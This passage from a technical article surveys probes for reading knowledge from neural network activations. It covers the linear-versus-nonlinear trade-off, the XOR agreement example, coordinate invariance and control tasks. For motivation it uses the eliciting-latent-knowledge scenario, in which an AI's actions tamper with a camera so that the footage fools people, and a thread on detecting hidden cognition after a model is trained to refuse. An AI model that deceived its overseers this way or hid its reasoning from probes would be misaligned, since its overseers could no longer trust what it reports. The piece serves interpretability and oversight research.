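# Probes between linear and unrestricted: reading nonlinearly stored knowledge without letting the probe work out the answer

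## What a readout is and why its power matters

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact off the internal activity of a neural network. Without changing the network, they run it on many inputs and record the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They label each input with the fact, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a claim is true, and train the probe to predict the label from the recorded numbers. If the probe does well on new inputs, the numbers carry information about the fact. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the method's most productive years between 2016 and 2019, when researchers compiled a long catalogue of what a layer contains, from syntactic categories to sentence length. They also warn that drawing conclusions from such findings still takes care. What a finding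 shows depends heavily on how much the probe can compute by itself.

The recorded numbers are called activations. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes those sums through some simple nonlinear function. A unit that produces one such number is a neuron. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a running vector called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, gives the arithmetic. A layer first adds the output of its attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output of its feed-forward block, which works on the token alone:

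x′ = x + attention(x)

x_next = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of everything earlier components have added to it, and most probes take this vector as input.

A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a fact can correspond to a direction in that space, so that the point lies further along the direction when the fact holds. A linear probe is trained to find such a direction. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. Networks seem to use more directions than they have dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines this hypothesis, superposition, as the storage of more features than there are neurons, in overlapping combinations of activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this causes interference,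 in which features share dimensions and a single neuron comes to respond to several unrelated things. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore separates two properties. A feature is linearly represented if it enters the activations as a direction. It is linearly accessible, which is all a linear probe can test for, if a single weighted sum recovers its value to within some tolerance.

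### Predictor and reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known explanation of why anyone would want to read a network's knowledge from its internal state. Its example is an AI system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without in some sense working out that tampering would take place, so its internal state should contain information about the tampering.

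To get at that information, Christiano and colleagues consider training a second output, which they call the reporter, on top of the predictor's internal computation. The reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and at least two very different reporters fit those answers equally well. The direct translator translates the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe on seeing the predicted footage. The two agree on every easy case but give different answers once the tampering is too clever for a person to notice. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

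These terms are useful beyond the vault. From here on, a predictor is any trained network whose knowledge we want to read, and a reporter is anything trained to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. A probe is a small reporter. Researchers at Anthropic still benchmark linear probes for this purpose. Each probe scores a statement's truth along one direction in the activations. One of the training methods fits the probe on easy labelled questions in the hope that it will carry over to hard ones, much as Christiano and colleagues' baseline does.

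### Two ways for a readout to go wrong

Before training a probe, a researcher chooses a readout class, the set of functions that training can pick from. One such class is all weighted sums, and another is all networks with a single hidden layer of 50 units. A readout can mislead in two ways.

A linear probe can miss knowledge that the predictor has. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that linear readouts became the norm in neuroscience because many neuroscientists thought a weighted sum most closely approximated what the next brain region could extract. It also notes that nearly all layer-to-layer transformations in language networks are nonlinear, so later layers may well use information that no weighted sum reveals. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is absent, and *Excess Separability* (2026) describes this view as the consensus among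 probing researchers.

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* shows how much a finding can depend on the choice of probe. The interpretability company trained probes to predict a language model's final answer on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark, while the model was still reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens reached at most 31.85% accuracy, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Anyone who ran only these probes would have concluded that the answer was barely present. Attention probes, which learn how to weigh many tokens together, reached 87.98%. Some of that gap must come from seeing more tokens and some from the more flexible function, but these two figures alone don't show how much each contributes.

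The opposite error is to supply an answer that the predictor never reached. *Excess Separability* notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, provided the activations preserve the relevant parts of the input. High accuracy then shows little more than that the activations preserved those parts. The human simulator is a reporter that makes this error, because it takes the predicted footage and does the rest of the inference itself.

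*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) examines networks that model atoms and molecules. The study removed from the activations everything that a linear fit could attribute to chemical composition, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression, a linear method, explained none of the variance (R² of about −0.003). Gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, explained between 68% and 95% of it by using nonlinear traces of composition that the linear removal had left behind. The study calls this inflation and recommends linear probes for such work, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure what is linearly accessible. If the aim is to find out whether the activations still contain any information about composition, the same results show that ridge regression missed it.

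This ambiguity has divided researchers for some time. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) describes two schools. One holds that probes should be linear, because a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its last layer. The other wants probes as complex as necessary to extract all the relevant information. The first school risks missing information that the network stores nonlinearly, while the second risks crediting the network with an answer that the probe worked out.

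### The factoring argument

A commenter argued for weak probes in the discussion under the forum post *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*. The commenter had proposed training a language model to solve the knapsack problem, a hard packing puzzle, and training a probe to read the solution from the model's activations. The next step was to train the model to refuse such puzzles and check whether the probe still finds the solution. Another participant objected that a working probe shows only that some activations correlate with the solution, and that a failing probe does not prove the model has stopped thinking about it.

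The reply was an extreme example. Suppose a model is given a large number n that is the product of two primes, and a linear probe consistently retrieves the remainder when the smaller prime, p, is divided by 3. Nobody knows a fast way to find p from n when the primes are large, and a weighted sum of activations certainly can't do it, so the model must have done the factoring. The commenter conceded that the model might not be "literally thinking about" the remainder, but it must still have done nearly all the computation needed to find it. The probe could do a small part, so if a problem takes ten layers to solve, the model could supply nine and the probe the tenth.

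The argument requires a hard question, a probe that does little computation, and consistent success on new numbers, so that the probe cannot have memorized the answers. The probe need not be linear. A probe that multiplies a few activations together cannot factor large numbers either, so for hard enough questions the argument also covers probes much more powerful than linear ones.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) gives a related formal argument. It assumes that the existing model holds no information about the labels and that the labels amount to N bits of incompressible data, then derives an upper limit on the accuracy that a probe of fixed capacity can reach on its training set. This limit falls to the level of guessing as N grows, so high accuracy at large N refutes the assumption that the model holds no information about the labels. However, the bound limits what a probe can memorize,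 while the factoring argument is about what it can compute. The bound doesn't apply to labels that follow from a short rule, because such labels are compressible and a small probe can learn the rule.

The main objection to relying on this argument in practice is that most questions people put to probes are nothing like factoring. If an answer follows in one easy step from facts that the activations already encode, a probe that can compute that step will succeed whether or not the predictor ever computed it. A linear probe can also do fairly well by adding up easy clues, as *An experiment on hidden cognition*, a related follow-up, found. It used short user profiles (gender, employment, education and so on) and a branching rule that was true for half of them. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had never been given the rule, predicted the rule's outcome 74% of the time.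 Gender correlates with the outcome, and by the frequencies in the post, guessing from gender alone would be right about 65% of the time. After the model was trained to act on the rule, a linear probe reached 100% from layer 13.

The jump from 74% to 100% is good evidence that the trained model computed the rule, but only because the author had measured the starting point. When the author later trained the behaviour away, probe accuracy settled near 90% at first, and the author said they did not know what such a number corresponds to.

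### Two facts and the question whether they agree

The smallest case in which both errors threaten at once needs only two facts, a and b, each either +1 or −1. In the vault, a could be whether the camera will show the diamond and b whether the diamond will really be there. Suppose that the predictor's activations at some layer are

h = a·u + b·v + r

where u and v are two separate directions and r is everything else. A linear probe reads a without trouble, and another reads b. The question of interest is whether the two agree, because the camera misleads exactly when they do not.

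The example requires that r carry no hint of the answer, a condition that real networks often violate. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks (2024) that models commonly contain a direction for the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two features. XOR is true when exactly one of the features holds, which is the opposite of agreement, so a linear probe would be able to read the answer directly from that direction.

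A linear probe on h can then do no better than a score of the form αa + βb + c, where training sets α, β and c. There are four cases.

| a | b | Agree? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | α + β + c |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −α − β + c |
| +1 | −1 | no | α − β + c |
| −1 | +1 | no | −α + β + c |

A correct probe gives both "yes" cases scores above zero and both "no" cases scores below zero. But the two "yes" scores add up to 2c, and so do the two "no" scores, and 2c cannot be both positive and negative. So no choice of weights works, however much training data there is. Geometrically, the four points are the corners of a parallelogram with the agreeing cases at opposite corners, and no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other.

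A well-placed line can still get three of the four corners right. Standard training does not usually find even that, since the errors pull the weights equally in every direction and leave them near zero. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, built this example in 64 dimensions, and their linear probe scored 0.501 in balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing. A quadratic probe scored 1.000 because it can multiply pairs of activations, and the product ab is +1 when the facts agree and −1 when they do not. Minsky and Papert pointed out in 1969 that a single-layer network cannot compute XOR, but adding one hidden layer is enough. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) shows a layer of two hidden units doing it by joining two of the corners into a stripe. This solution goes wrong outside the range of the training data.

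A richer probe therefore answers the question perfectly, but its accuracy doesn't show whether the predictor itself compares a and b. Two predictors could have identical activations at this layer but use them differently. The later layers of one might multiply a by b and act on the result, while those of the other use a and b for separate purposes and never combine them. The probe would get the same perfect score on both because it receives the same vectors.

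Researchers often take a gap between linear and nonlinear probes as a sign of nonlinear representation, and *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this inference explicitly. In the agreement example, the gap is as large as possible even though both facts are stored linearly and the only nonlinear step is in the probe. Lee and Kondor's test on Pythia, a family of small open language models, has the same limitation. They gave the models sentences stating whether each of A, B and C is true, trained a linear probe for each, and fitted another classifier to the probes' scores. At every layer they tried, this classifier could compute the XOR of A and B only if it included products of two scores. It received only the separate scores, so it must have compared A and B itself, and the test does not show whether Pythia ever did.

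### Between linear and unrestricted

Several kinds of readout lie between an unrestricted weighted sum and a network large enough to solve the task alone. Sparse probes use a weighted sum of only a few inputs, which makes them weaker than an ordinary linear probe when those inputs are neurons. The inputs can also be the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. This rewriting is nonlinear and happens before the probe is trained on labels. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compare sparse probes on these latents with linear and attention probes. Quadratic and other low-degree polynomial probes add products of activations. Structural probes read relations between words from learned distances between their vectors, and kernel probes use a similarity function between pairs of activation vectors.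 Small multilayer probes have a hidden layer. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used such probes to read the board position from a network trained on Othello moves.

The next sections cover the decisions to make before fitting a probe: what it may compute, which controls expose its own contribution, and whether a linear probe is missing anything. Later sections discuss the classes in roughly the order above, from sparse to multilayer, then tests of a positive result, and finally how far any fixed limit on a reporter can hold.

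## Deciding what the probe is allowed to compute

A researcher can weaken a probe in several ways. They can restrict which functions it forms, by capping the degree of a polynomial or the number of layers in a network. They can limit how many activations it uses or how large its weights may grow. They can also fix most of the probe in advance, so that training on labels can change only a small part of it. A parameter count doesn't reflect all of these limits, and a probe that looks weak under one of them can be strong under another.

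### Four limits that come apart

The residual stream of Mistral-7B, one of the open language models that Lee and Kondor used, has 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe has one weight per dimension. A full second-degree probe has a coefficient for each of the 4,096 squares and each of the 8,386,560 pairs of different activations. A probe can compare two facts with far fewer weights by multiplying two weighted sums. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units has 262,144 weights into the layer (64 × 4,096), 64 weights out of it and 65 constants.

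| Probe | Numbers that training sets |
|---|---|
| One weighted sum | 4,096 |
| Product of two weighted sums | 8,192 |
| One hidden layer of 64 units | 262,273 |
| All second-degree terms | 8,390,656 |

Only the hidden-layer figure includes constants, and the last row leaves out the linear terms.

By this count the hidden-layer probe is much smaller than the full quadratic probe, but each can compute functions that the other can't. The quadratic probe can compare thousands of pairs of directions at once, while the hidden-layer probe depends on only 64 weighted sums of the activations. But a few hidden units can compute whether an odd number of three facts hold, which no quadratic probe can do.

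Parameter counts are a better guide to how much a probe can memorize. A linear probe with a constant term can fit any yes/no labels on 4,097 activation vectors if no vector is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). But it can't compute whether the facts a and b from the previous section agree, even though there are only four cases. If the remainder r varies enough from input to input, a linear probe trained on 4,000 examples of this task can label all of them correctly and still do no better than chance on new ones.

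Limiting the number of inputs instead reduces the number of possible probes. Suppose a probe uses 16 of the 16,384 latents in a sparse autoencoder and answers yes when the number of active latents among those 16 reaches a threshold. Listing 16 latents at 14 bits each takes 224 bits, but about 44 of those are redundant because the order doesn't matter, which leaves about 180. The threshold adds 4 bits, so there are fewer than 2¹⁸⁴ possible probes. If a researcher labels 250 inputs by flipping a coin, the chance that any of these probes fits all the labels is below 2¹⁸⁴/2²⁵⁰, or 2⁻⁶⁶. Real sparse probes also fit 16 weights, which add more bits depending on how precisely the weights are specified. The next section covers codelength, a measure that accounts for this.

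The count is only 180 bits because nearly everything in such a probe was fixed before anyone supplied a label. The autoencoder's encoder alone has 16,384 × 4,096 = 67,108,864 weights. In the simplest design, each latent is a weighted sum of the residual stream, with negative values set to zero. The probe is therefore nonlinear in the stream and can compute answers that no linear probe on the stream can, but the labels determine only which latents enter the score and with what weights. A k-sparse probe on the neurons of a feed-forward block works the same way, except that the inner weights come from the predictor's own training.

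A cap on weight size limits how far apart a probe can score two groups of activations. If the groups lie a distance δ apart, a linear probe whose weight vector has length L can separate their scores by at most Lδ. Scores of +1 and −1 therefore require L to be at least 2/δ, and a cap of 10 rules them out for any gap smaller than 0.2. The probe may still get the sign right, since the sign doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but under a cap the training error falls faster when the probe relies on large differences. The cap thus biases training towards facts that correspond to large differences in the activations.

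A cap on weight size can remove most of the nonlinearity from a multilayer probe with tanh hidden units but none from one with ReLU units. The S-shaped tanh function is nearly straight around zero, so small weights make a network of tanh units almost linear. A ReLU unit outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger, so it has a bend at zero however small the weights are.

### The agreement example, class by class

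In the two-fact example, the predictor's activations were h = a·u + b·v + r. Suppose that the next feed-forward block contains two ReLU neurons that compute

n₁ = max(0, a + b)

n₂ = max(0, −a − b)

One neuron outputs 2 and the other 0 when the facts agree, and both output 0 when they disagree. A 2-sparse probe that adds the two outputs and answers yes when the sum is above 1 is always right, and the predictor has already compared the facts. If every neuron instead depends only on a or only on b, the four-corner argument applies again and no sparse probe on the neurons works.

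A multilayer probe on h can learn the same two units from labels. The two probes then compute the same function of h, and differ only in whether their inner weights came from the predictor's training or the researcher's labels. So we can't tell how much inference a probe added just from knowing which functions it can compute.

| Readout | How it can answer | Where the comparison takes place |
|---|---|---|
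| Linear, on the stream | It can't | Nowhere |
| k-sparse, on neurons | n₁ + n₂ is above 1 | In the predictor, if it has such neurons |
| k-sparse, on latents | A "both true" latent or a "both false" latent is active | In the autoencoder, if it learned such latents |
| Quadratic | The product ab is positive | In the probe |
| Structural | The squared distance (a − b)² is near 0 | In the probe |
| Kernel | The nearest labelled examples say yes | In the similarity function and the stored examples |
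| Multilayer | The same sum as for the neurons | In the probe's hidden layer |

The row for latents is the hardest to interpret. Training for sparsity can favour joint latents such as "both true", because one joint latent replaces two separate ones. But the encoder can build a joint latent from separately stored facts, so finding one doesn't show that the predictor ever combined them. The labels didn't cause the comparison either, since it came from a third network trained without any information about the question a researcher would later ask. If the dictionary has only separate latents for a and b, the probe fails for the same reason a linear one does.

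If the two facts sit at different tokens, and one weighted sum reads a from the first token's vector and b from the second's, the structural probe's squared difference is 0 when the facts agree and 4 when they don't. A kernel probe whose similarity falls off with distance works more crudely, giving each new vector the answer that goes with nearby training vectors. It can therefore succeed by storing examples of all four combinations of a and b. In that case, it looks up the result of a comparison made by whoever labeled the examples.

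Even the row for neurons doesn't show whether later layers use the comparison, because a wide feed-forward block will contain many neurons that respond to mixtures of a and b anyway.

### Which classes survive a change of coordinates

Sparsity and weight size both depend on the coordinates used for the activations. Lee and Kondor ask which classes of probe do not depend on this choice. They imagine two language models that give the same output scores on every input. Because the models behave identically, Lee and Kondor argue that each probe on the first should have a counterpart in the same class on the second.

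At the last layer they can say exactly how the two models may differ. Each model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a weighted sum of its final activation vector. Pick d tokens whose weight vectors are linearly independent, where d is the number of dimensions. Their scores give d linear equations in d unknowns, which determine the final vector completely. Let the rows of L be the chosen weight vectors in one model and those of L* the weight vectors for the same tokens in the other, with h and h* as the final activation vectors. The scores are equal, so

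L*h* = Lh, and therefore h* = (L*)⁻¹Lh.

Each vector is an invertible linear function of the other. If the output layer also adds a constant to each score, the vectors can differ by a shift too, which makes the map between them affine. The proof requires both models to have the same number of dimensions, and their activations and output weights must span all of them. When the scores agree only approximately, the vectors still match approximately after the best linear map, but the error can be large along directions that barely affect the scores.

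The theorem concerns classes of probes in which every score is a weighted sum of the same finite list of continuous functions. Such a class survives a change of coordinates if rewriting the activations in the new coordinates turns every probe in the class into a probe that is also in the class. Lee and Kondor prove that, apart from the class containing only the zero function, the only such classes that survive every affine change of coordinates are the sets of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree one gives the linear probes, and degree two gives the full quadratic probes.

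The proof first rules out everything except polynomials and exponentials. A class that survives shifts also contains the derivatives of its members, since a derivative is the limit of scaled differences between a function and a slightly shifted copy of it. A finite list that is closed under differentiation can contain only polynomials, exponentials and their products (waves such as sine count as exponentials here). Exponentials are ruled out because the class must also survive stretching the coordinates. If it contains eˣ, it must contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite list generates them all. Mixing coordinates then adds the remaining polynomials. For example, a class with x₁² also has x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)², and subtracting the first two from the third leaves 2x₁x₂.

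The same step shows why a limit on the number of terms fails. The polynomial x₁² has one term, but replacing x₁ with x₁ + x₂ gives x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², which has three. A limit on the number of products of weighted sums still works, because a linear change of coordinates turns each weighted sum into another weighted sum. Shifting the coordinates adds constants to the weighted sums, so the probe must also be allowed those constants and some lower-degree terms.

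Lee and Kondor tested the difference in 64 dimensions. Their target was a product of two weighted sums, plus a third weighted sum and some noise. They fitted a full quadratic probe and a sparse one that used only the 50 terms most correlated with the target, then applied random affine changes of coordinates, 20 for each of five random seeds. They rewrote the full quadratic's coefficients algebraically for the new coordinates, and it reproduced its old scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. The sparse probe, still confined to its original 50 terms, fell to an average R² of −18.3, which means its squared error was about 19 times that of always guessing the target's mean.

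That collapse is weaker evidence against sparse probes than it looks, because nobody refitted the probe after the change. Its 50 terms then stood for different functions, and a researcher training a new probe in the new coordinates would choose other terms. The experiment shows that a fitted sparse probe doesn't carry over to new coordinates, but it didn't test how well a newly trained one would do.

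In another test, they did retrain the probes, on 29-dimensional summaries of activations from Pythia-70m. After each of 20 affine changes, they measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Variation across coordinates (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.969 | 0.0008 |
| One product of weighted sums | 0.985 | 0.0011 |
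| Squares only | 0.978 | 0.0030 |
| Full quadratic | 0.985 | 0.0040 |
| Multilayer, matched parameters | 0.848 | 0.1883 |

These results don't fully match the theorem. The full quadratic probe varied slightly more than the probe with squares but no cross terms, even though only the latter's class of functions changes with the coordinates. The multilayer probe varied by far the most, although the class of networks with a fixed number of hidden units also stays the same under every affine change of coordinates, because the first layer's weights can absorb the change. Its instability must have come from training, including any penalty on large weights, rather than from the functions available to it.

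Multilayer probes fall outside the theorem for another reason. Adding two networks with 64 hidden units each can produce one that needs 128, so these networks don't form a class of weighted sums of functions from a fixed list. Neither do the single-product probes that Lee and Kondor recommend, since the sum of two products is usually not a single product. The theorem therefore singles out polynomials only by combining invariance with their definition of a shallow probe as a weighted sum of functions from a finite list, which is a reasonable way to keep a probe small but not the only one.

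### Where the symmetry holds

Lee and Kondor prove the affine symmetry for the final readout and acknowledge that earlier layers may have weaker or only approximate symmetries. Researchers usually probe earlier layers, so it matters which changes of coordinates those layers permit.

One can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream without changing what the network computes. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the algebra. If each activation vector, written as a row h, becomes hQ for some rotation Q, and each weight matrix W that reads from the stream becomes QᵀW, then (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, and everything downstream stays the same. In many transformers, a normalization step called RMSNorm first divides the vector by the typical size of its coordinates. *ARO* (2026) explains that this step is compatible with rotations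 as long as the input embeddings, every layer and the output layer all use the same one. Stretching some coordinates more than others would change the size the network divides by, so not every affine change of coordinates leaves the computation exactly the same.

If a class of probes only has to stay the same under rotation, it need not consist of polynomials. For example, the scores α + β·exp(−‖h‖²), where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector, are weighted sums of two fixed functions, one of which is not a polynomial. Rotation leaves these scores unchanged because it preserves length. For the same reason, rotation preserves a cap on the length of a linear probe's weight vector, although stretching the coordinates would not. Sparse probes on autoencoder latents also meet the requirement, because the encoder can absorb a rotation, like any other matrix that reads the residual stream,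 leaving the value of every latent unchanged.

The neurons inside a feed-forward block allow much less freedom, because the network applies its nonlinearity to each one separately. If two neurons receive 1 and −1, applying ReLU to each gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1, whereas adding the inputs before applying ReLU gives 0. Mixing neurons before the nonlinearity is therefore not the same as mixing them afterwards. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves that one kind of invertible change, reordering the neurons, can always pass through a nonlinearity. For ReLU, the only other freedom is to multiply each neuron by a positive number, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). *Relative Representations* (2024) gives a similar description for the sigmoid and for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

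A probe on k neurons is still a probe on k neurons after the neurons are reordered or rescaled, so the argument against sparsity doesn't apply to neurons, which have a privileged basis (coordinates that are individually meaningful). It applies more strongly to a probe restricted to a few coordinates of the residual stream, because those coordinates could in principle be rotated freely.

In practice the stream's coordinates are not completely arbitrary. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the hidden states of 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most correlated coordinate of another, measured the correlation on held-out sentences, and repeated the procedure after random rotations. With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 in the original coordinates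 and 0.25 after a full rotation. The difference was small but went the same way in all 12 pairs. The match with human brain responses to the same sentences also fell after rotation, by about 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. The original coordinates still fell well short of the best rotation they found.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites a likely cause: Adam, a standard training algorithm, adjusts the size of its updates separately for each coordinate, so training does not treat all rotations alike even where the architecture does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports privileged axes in the attention and feed-forward branches of transformers but none in the residual stream. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully if the hidden states in the first paper came from the residual stream, as they normally do. However, an effect of 0.02 in correlation would be easy to miss. Either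 way, such a small effect is a weak basis for choosing a handful of residual stream coordinates.

Where the coordinates do mean something, rotation-invariant training methods need more data. A method is rotation-invariant if rotating all the data leaves its predictions unchanged, as is the case for ordinary gradient descent on a linear probe that starts from zero. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied linear classifiers with d Gaussian inputs, of which only s matter. Each of the n labels is a random yes or no with a probability that depends on the relevant inputs. They proved that any rotation-invariant method has an excess error of at least order (d − 1)/n. Writing each weight as a product of two numbers and training both breaks the symmetry and reduces the excess error to order s·log(d)/n. Warmuth (2024),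 in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, had found a similar gap for sparse linear problems with added noise.

Both methods can represent the same linear functions, so the gap comes only from how training uses the labels. If 16 of 4,096 inputs matter, (d − 1) is 4,095 and s·log(d) is about 133, a ratio of roughly 31, ignoring the unknown constants in the two bounds. The saving depends on the fact being concentrated in a few of the given coordinates. If it is spread over most of them, s approaches d and the advantage disappears.

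## Setting controls for the probe's own contribution

A probe can add to an answer by memorizing which label goes with which input, or by working out the label from facts that the activations hold separately. Most of the standard controls are designed to catch memorization, and several of these can't detect whether the probe worked out the label. It is best to choose the controls, and the split between training and test data, before fitting anything, because someone who has already seen a high accuracy can usually find a comparison that makes it look good.

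### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring memorization directly. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. To build a control task, the researcher draws a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, in the proportions in which the real tags occur. Each occurrence of a word then carries that word's random tag, whatever the sentence. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on these labels with the same settings and computes

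selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The predictor can't have learned the random tags, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. It can't do this for words absent from its training data, which limits control accuracy. If 95% of the test words also occur in the training data and a guess is right half the time, the limit is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 97.5%.

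Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers. On the first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, though they could raise it by constraining the probe. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the hidden-layer probe could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Control accuracy shows what memorization could achieve, not whether the probe relied on it for the real tags, so the 26.0 points are not the part of the linear probe's score that came from the network.

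Researchers still use control tasks regularly. Barez and colleagues include them among the standards they think every probing study should meet. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) used random labels to check multilayer probes on BERT and a small Llama model, and found lower control accuracy on all five of its tasks.

Such a check can detect memorization only if the items given random labels appear in both the training and test data. Words do, so a probe can improve its control score by remembering each word's tag. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) instead drew a random answer from A to D for each question in a visual benchmark. It used five-fold cross-validation, which tests each question on a probe trained without it. Remembering one question's letter doesn't help with another, so a probe of any size should score about 25% on the control. The study reports selectivity above 25 points at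 one position in the model's sequence and below 10 at another. These figures are useful as accuracy above guessing, but they don't measure how much the probe could memorize.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) studied networks that keep track of a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. Its control gave each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, which preserves any pattern tied to position but breaks the link to the input. On the odd/even task, control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. The real probes therefore weren't relying on position. However, a probe that counted the ones itself would produce the same results, because it would also fail on the shuffled labels.

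A suitable train-test split can prevent a probe from benefiting from memorization, which is often simpler than measuring how much it memorizes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the letters in words, uses no control tasks because none of its test words occur in training. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning. Activations from the same piece of reasoning are very similar, so they kept all activations from the same question in one fold. With this split, linear probes still reached an average AUROC of 0.84 across 25 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B.

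Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, is hard to interpret when the probe's training and test data share no inputs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity during the training of two Pythia models. For properties of short word sequences, no test sequence occurred in the probe's training data, so the control R² was always negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real score. For two properties of grammatical structure, selectivity was negative throughout training but rose steadily. It's safer to report both scores than only their difference.

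### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Another control keeps the labels but replaces the predictor with a copy that has random weights. The researcher runs the same inputs through the copy and trains the same kind of probe on its activations. The copy has learned nothing, so the difference in accuracy between the two probes estimates what the predictor's training contributed.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran this control alongside a control task on GPT-2. They also tried a readout with no separate classifier, training 200 vectors to place in front of the input and letting GPT-2 produce the tag. The table gives accuracy in percent.

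| Readout | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Learned prompt | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |

The two controls give opposite results for the prompt. Its selectivity is the lowest of the three (19.80 points, against 24.43 and 40.81), which suggests that it memorizes the most. But on the random network it scores barely above the 12.58% achieved by always giving the most common tag, so by that test it learns the least by itself.

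Li and colleagues traced the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. They found that it also depends on the network. When they randomized GPT-2, the multilayer probe's control accuracy dropped from 69.58% to 45.71%, and the prompt's dropped from 74.48% to 7.66%. A trained network makes words easier to identify, and a probe must identify a word before it can output the tag it memorized for that word.

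This is a good objection to treating control accuracy as a property of the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang had already used the fact that control accuracy also depends on the activations. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word.

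Control accuracy is still a narrower measure of how easily a given kind of probe can look up words in given activations. It still ranks probes on the same activations, and the multilayer probe memorized more than the linear one on both versions of GPT-2. A low control accuracy also still limits how much of a high score on the real task could come from looking up words. But a control accuracy measured on one network doesn't apply to another. Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, since a probe that infers the property from other facts can also be highly selective.

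The untrained baseline depends on how much of the network the researcher randomizes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. A probe then tagged 95.7% of words correctly, compared with 97.8% with the trained layers. When Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2, probe accuracy was below 50%. Most of the difference between the two untrained baselines probably comes from the word vectors, because many words nearly always take the same tag.

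Using this baseline can also overstate what the predictor learned. Suppose training teaches the predictor to extract the facts a and b from a long text, and the probe compares them. The probe fails on the untrained copy because neither fact is available there. The gap between the two scores is real, but it isn't all due to what the predictor learned, because the probe did the comparison.

One can also train the probe on the raw input, such as word vectors that carry no context. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that baselines of this kind belong in the definition of the claim. The full input determines a deterministic network's activations, so the network can rearrange the input's information but can't add to it. The comparison is only as good as the encoding of the input, though, because a baseline is easy to beat if it receives the text in a form the probe can't use.

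### Codelength

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. The receiver also needs the probe, and the online code pays for it indirectly:

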